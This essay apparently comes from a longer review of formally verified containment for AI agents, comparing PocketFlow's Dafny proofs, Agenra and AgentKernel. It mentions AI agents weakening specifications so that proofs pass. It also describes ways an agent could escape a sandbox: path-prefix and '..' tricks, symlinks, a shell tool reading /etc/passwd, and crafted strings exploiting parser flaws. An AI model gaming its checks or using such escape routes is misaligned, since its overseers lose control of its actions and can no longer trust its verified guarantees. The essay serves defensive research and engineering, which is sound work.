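A policy's wording can determine which files an agent may read. In Moon and Varshney's published code, the rule about reading files checks that each path "StartsWith" the workspace's path. If this compares only the text, a workspace at `/work/agent` would also let the agent read `/work/agent-old/keys.txt`, which is in a different folder. Ending the workspace's path with a slash would exclude that file but not `/work/agent/../../etc/passwd`, which leads to `/etc/passwd` because each `..` means "go up one folder".

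Mistakes of this kind have occurred in real agent software. The Model Context Protocol is a standard way to connect language models to tools, and its reference file server is supposed to confine a model to certain folders. NVD's *CVE-2025-53110 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, reports that the server could give access to files outside those folders if their paths began with the same text as a permitted folder's path. OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) reports a related flaw in which a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another location) inside a permitted folder could lead to a file outside it.

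A proof that every path starts with the right text would have held during both failures. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) gives a similar example, "path is in sandbox", a condition that a person writes and whose meaning no proof establishes. For symbolic links, no condition on the text would be enough, because the same path can lead to different files at different times. The output adapter that opens the file has to find out where the path leads and make sure nobody can change where it leads before the read.

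### A safety rule with nothing to check

AI agents wrote most of the PocketFlow specifications and proofs. Moon and Varshney built a seven-stage pipeline in which one Claude model explores a workflow's code and another writes the formal description, the proof and any repairs. They worried that a model that had seen the code would write a specification that merely described it, so the proof could never fail. They therefore added an "information barrier", which lets the model that writes the safety condition see the action types and a fixed template, but not the code.

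The researchers applied the pipeline to two workflows, a file-reading agent and an agent that chooses which documents to read before answering a question. Some of the four runs included the barrier and some did not. Dafny accepted every proof, taking between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds for each path through a workflow. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes.

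One of the accepted specifications nevertheless lacked the essential condition. The document agent keeps a list called `docs_read`, and it may add a document only if the document appears in `allowed_docs`. The template had neither field. It had `tool_calls` and `allowed_tools`, and required every entry in the first to appear in the second.

With the barrier in place, the model adapted the template by recording each document as a tool call. The names were misleading, but the condition did restrict which documents the agent could read. Without the barrier, the model distinguished documents from tool calls and left `tool_calls` empty. A condition on every entry of an empty list is always true, or "vacuously true" in logic, so the proof would have succeeded even if the agent had read a forbidden salary file.

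Moon and Varshney had three checks in place, and this specification passed them all:

- The Dafny code must be free of syntax and type errors.
- The proof must fail if someone guts the invariant and empties the supporting lemmas.
- The proof must fail if a model plants a plausible mistake in it.

The two sabotaged proofs failed, as they should, because the specification also contained real conditions, such as those on the step counter and the history. Neither check examined each safety condition separately to see whether it ever had anything to restrict.

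An experiment like the one Fonseca and colleagues ran on IronFleet would probably have revealed more, because it damages the program instead of the proof. If someone had removed the document check from the agent, the proof would still have passed. Moon and Varshney instead propose confirming that each condition applies to at least one entry in some state the system can reach, but they had not yet added this check.

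*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) addresses a more deliberate version of the problem, in which an AI agent weakens a specification to get its proof accepted. Its safeguard freezes the specification after people have reviewed it. This prevents later tampering, but any condition that was already vacuous at the review would remain vacuous. The barrier did better in Moon and Varshney's experiment, although four runs are too few to show that it usually would. It also left a specification in which "tool call" meant "document", which a reviewer could easily misread.

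### Does the guarantee survive a better model?

Many AI safety methods depend on how the model behaves, and may stop working when a more capable model behaves differently. Moon and Varshney claim that their guarantee doesn't have this weakness. Moon applies the guarantee to systems that are "narrow, general, superintelligent, aligned, misaligned, or adversarial" in an announcement of a seminar on *Containment Verification*.

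The claim is correct at the typed boundary. The theorem covers every sequence of actions, including any that a more capable model might choose.

Moon and Varshney argue that the remaining condition is stable too, because the match between the specification and the running software is a property of ordinary code. This is only partly reassuring, because the chance that a model finds a gap in the software still depends on the model. Suppose a flaw in the parser causes a carefully constructed string to run as code. A weak model might never produce that string, while a strong model searching for a way out might produce it quickly. The theorem holds in both cases, but the stronger model increases the term for a path around the core in the sum of risks given earlier.

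The guarantee also depends on how narrow the actions are. Moon and Varshney concede that it no longer holds if one of the actions is a general shell command, which can run any program on the computer. If the approved list includes a tool called `shell`, for example, the model can use it to run `cat /etc/passwd`, which prints that file. The loop records a call to an approved tool but no file read, so the workspace rule doesn't apply. All three rules hold even though the agent has read a file outside the workspace.

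Less powerful tools pose a milder version of the same problem. The PocketFlow policy checks which tool the agent calls but not what it asks the tool to do, so an approved refund tool could pay any amount. Cedar's policies can limit the amount, and Moon and Varshney's method allows such conditions, but they did not prove any for PocketFlow.

They advise designers to offer the model a short list of specific actions. This is sensible for an agent that answers questions from a folder of documents, but much less practical for a coding agent, which has to run programs it has just written. For a coding agent, the useful limits have to come from a sandbox around the shell, and the proof about the loop contributes little.

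Some harms never appear at the boundary. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from their method because judging them requires interpreting what the model writes. An agent with permission to send emails can send a misleading one. As models become more persuasive, the same permitted action can do more damage, even though the guarantee about permitted actions has not weakened.

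### Checking the arguments as well

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a verified core that checks much more about each call. In the main example, an agent must send Alice the public parts of a confidential report, once. Before the mail tool runs, a compiled Lean program checks that the text came from the tool that removes confidential fields, that the address matches the one in a designated directory, and that the agent hasn't already used its one attempt. A failed attempt counts because the message may still have been sent.

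Shivakumar and colleagues also address whether the agent can still do its work. The PocketFlow rules leave this open, since a loop that rejected every action would satisfy all three. In Agenra, even giving an agent more permission can block a legitimate task. Suppose an agent has one permission to delete item B once and a second to delete item A once, and the core uses the first one that fits. If someone widens the first permission to cover either item, deleting A uses up that permission, and the remaining one doesn't cover B. Because both permissions now cover A, the agent could also delete A twice, which it should not be able to do.

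Agenra's certificates identify policy changes that keep every previously permitted sequence of calls possible. In a test of 51 policy changes, they correctly identified all 21 that met this condition and none of the other 30 were approved.

The trusted base still includes the Python code that translates policies, passes requests to the Lean core and invokes the tools. Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their boundary "does not isolate arbitrary Python code". The core also cannot verify the directory's answer, so it would approve a wrong address if an attacker had changed Alice's entry.

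### Three adapters and no machine-checked proof

In *AgentKernel*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose a more ambitious design that treats the whole agent as untrusted and lets it reach the outside world only through three adapters, one each for language models, tools and stored data. A security layer behind the adapters holds the agent's cryptographic keys, filters incoming text, labels memories by origin and restricts what tools can do.

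The restriction on tools addresses a weakness of the PocketFlow policy, which has no control over a tool once it is running. Before a tool starts, AgentKernel lists the files and network addresses the tool may use. It enforces the list with eBPF, which runs small checking programs inside the Linux kernel. The limits also apply to any programs the tool starts, so a malicious tool can't use them to escape the limits.

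Permissions from different sources combine by intersection, so one careless party can't give an agent more than the others allow. If the developer allows an agent to read files, write files and send email, the operator allows reading and email, and the current task allows only reading, the agent can only read files.

Zou and colleagues state security properties for each part of the design and argue for them informally, but they acknowledge that the properties "have not been mechanically verified" and leave formal proofs to later work. An intersection is by definition no larger than any of the sets that go into it, but proving that the software computes the right sets and enforces the result would be difficult. AgentKernel also has no proof of isolation like seL4's.

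The paper repeatedly calls the boundary "non-bypassable", but its security analysis assumes this and makes whoever deploys the system responsible for ensuring it. This is the same assumption as effect exclusivity, though here no theorem depends on it.

The trusted base is also much larger than PocketFlow's. It includes a central registry that issues identities to agents, the security layer, the adapters and part of the Linux kernel. It even includes two language models, one that screens incoming text and one that judges whether doubtful actions match the user's goal. Zou and colleagues have not yet measured how well these models resist attack or how the design performs under realistic workloads.

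The two approaches could still be useful together. The proof about PocketFlow assumes that nothing in the agent's process accesses files or the network except through the loop, and operating-system restrictions like those AgentKernel proposes could enforce much of that assumption. An engineer would have to run the agent's own code under those restrictions and allow only the loop's output adapter to open files.
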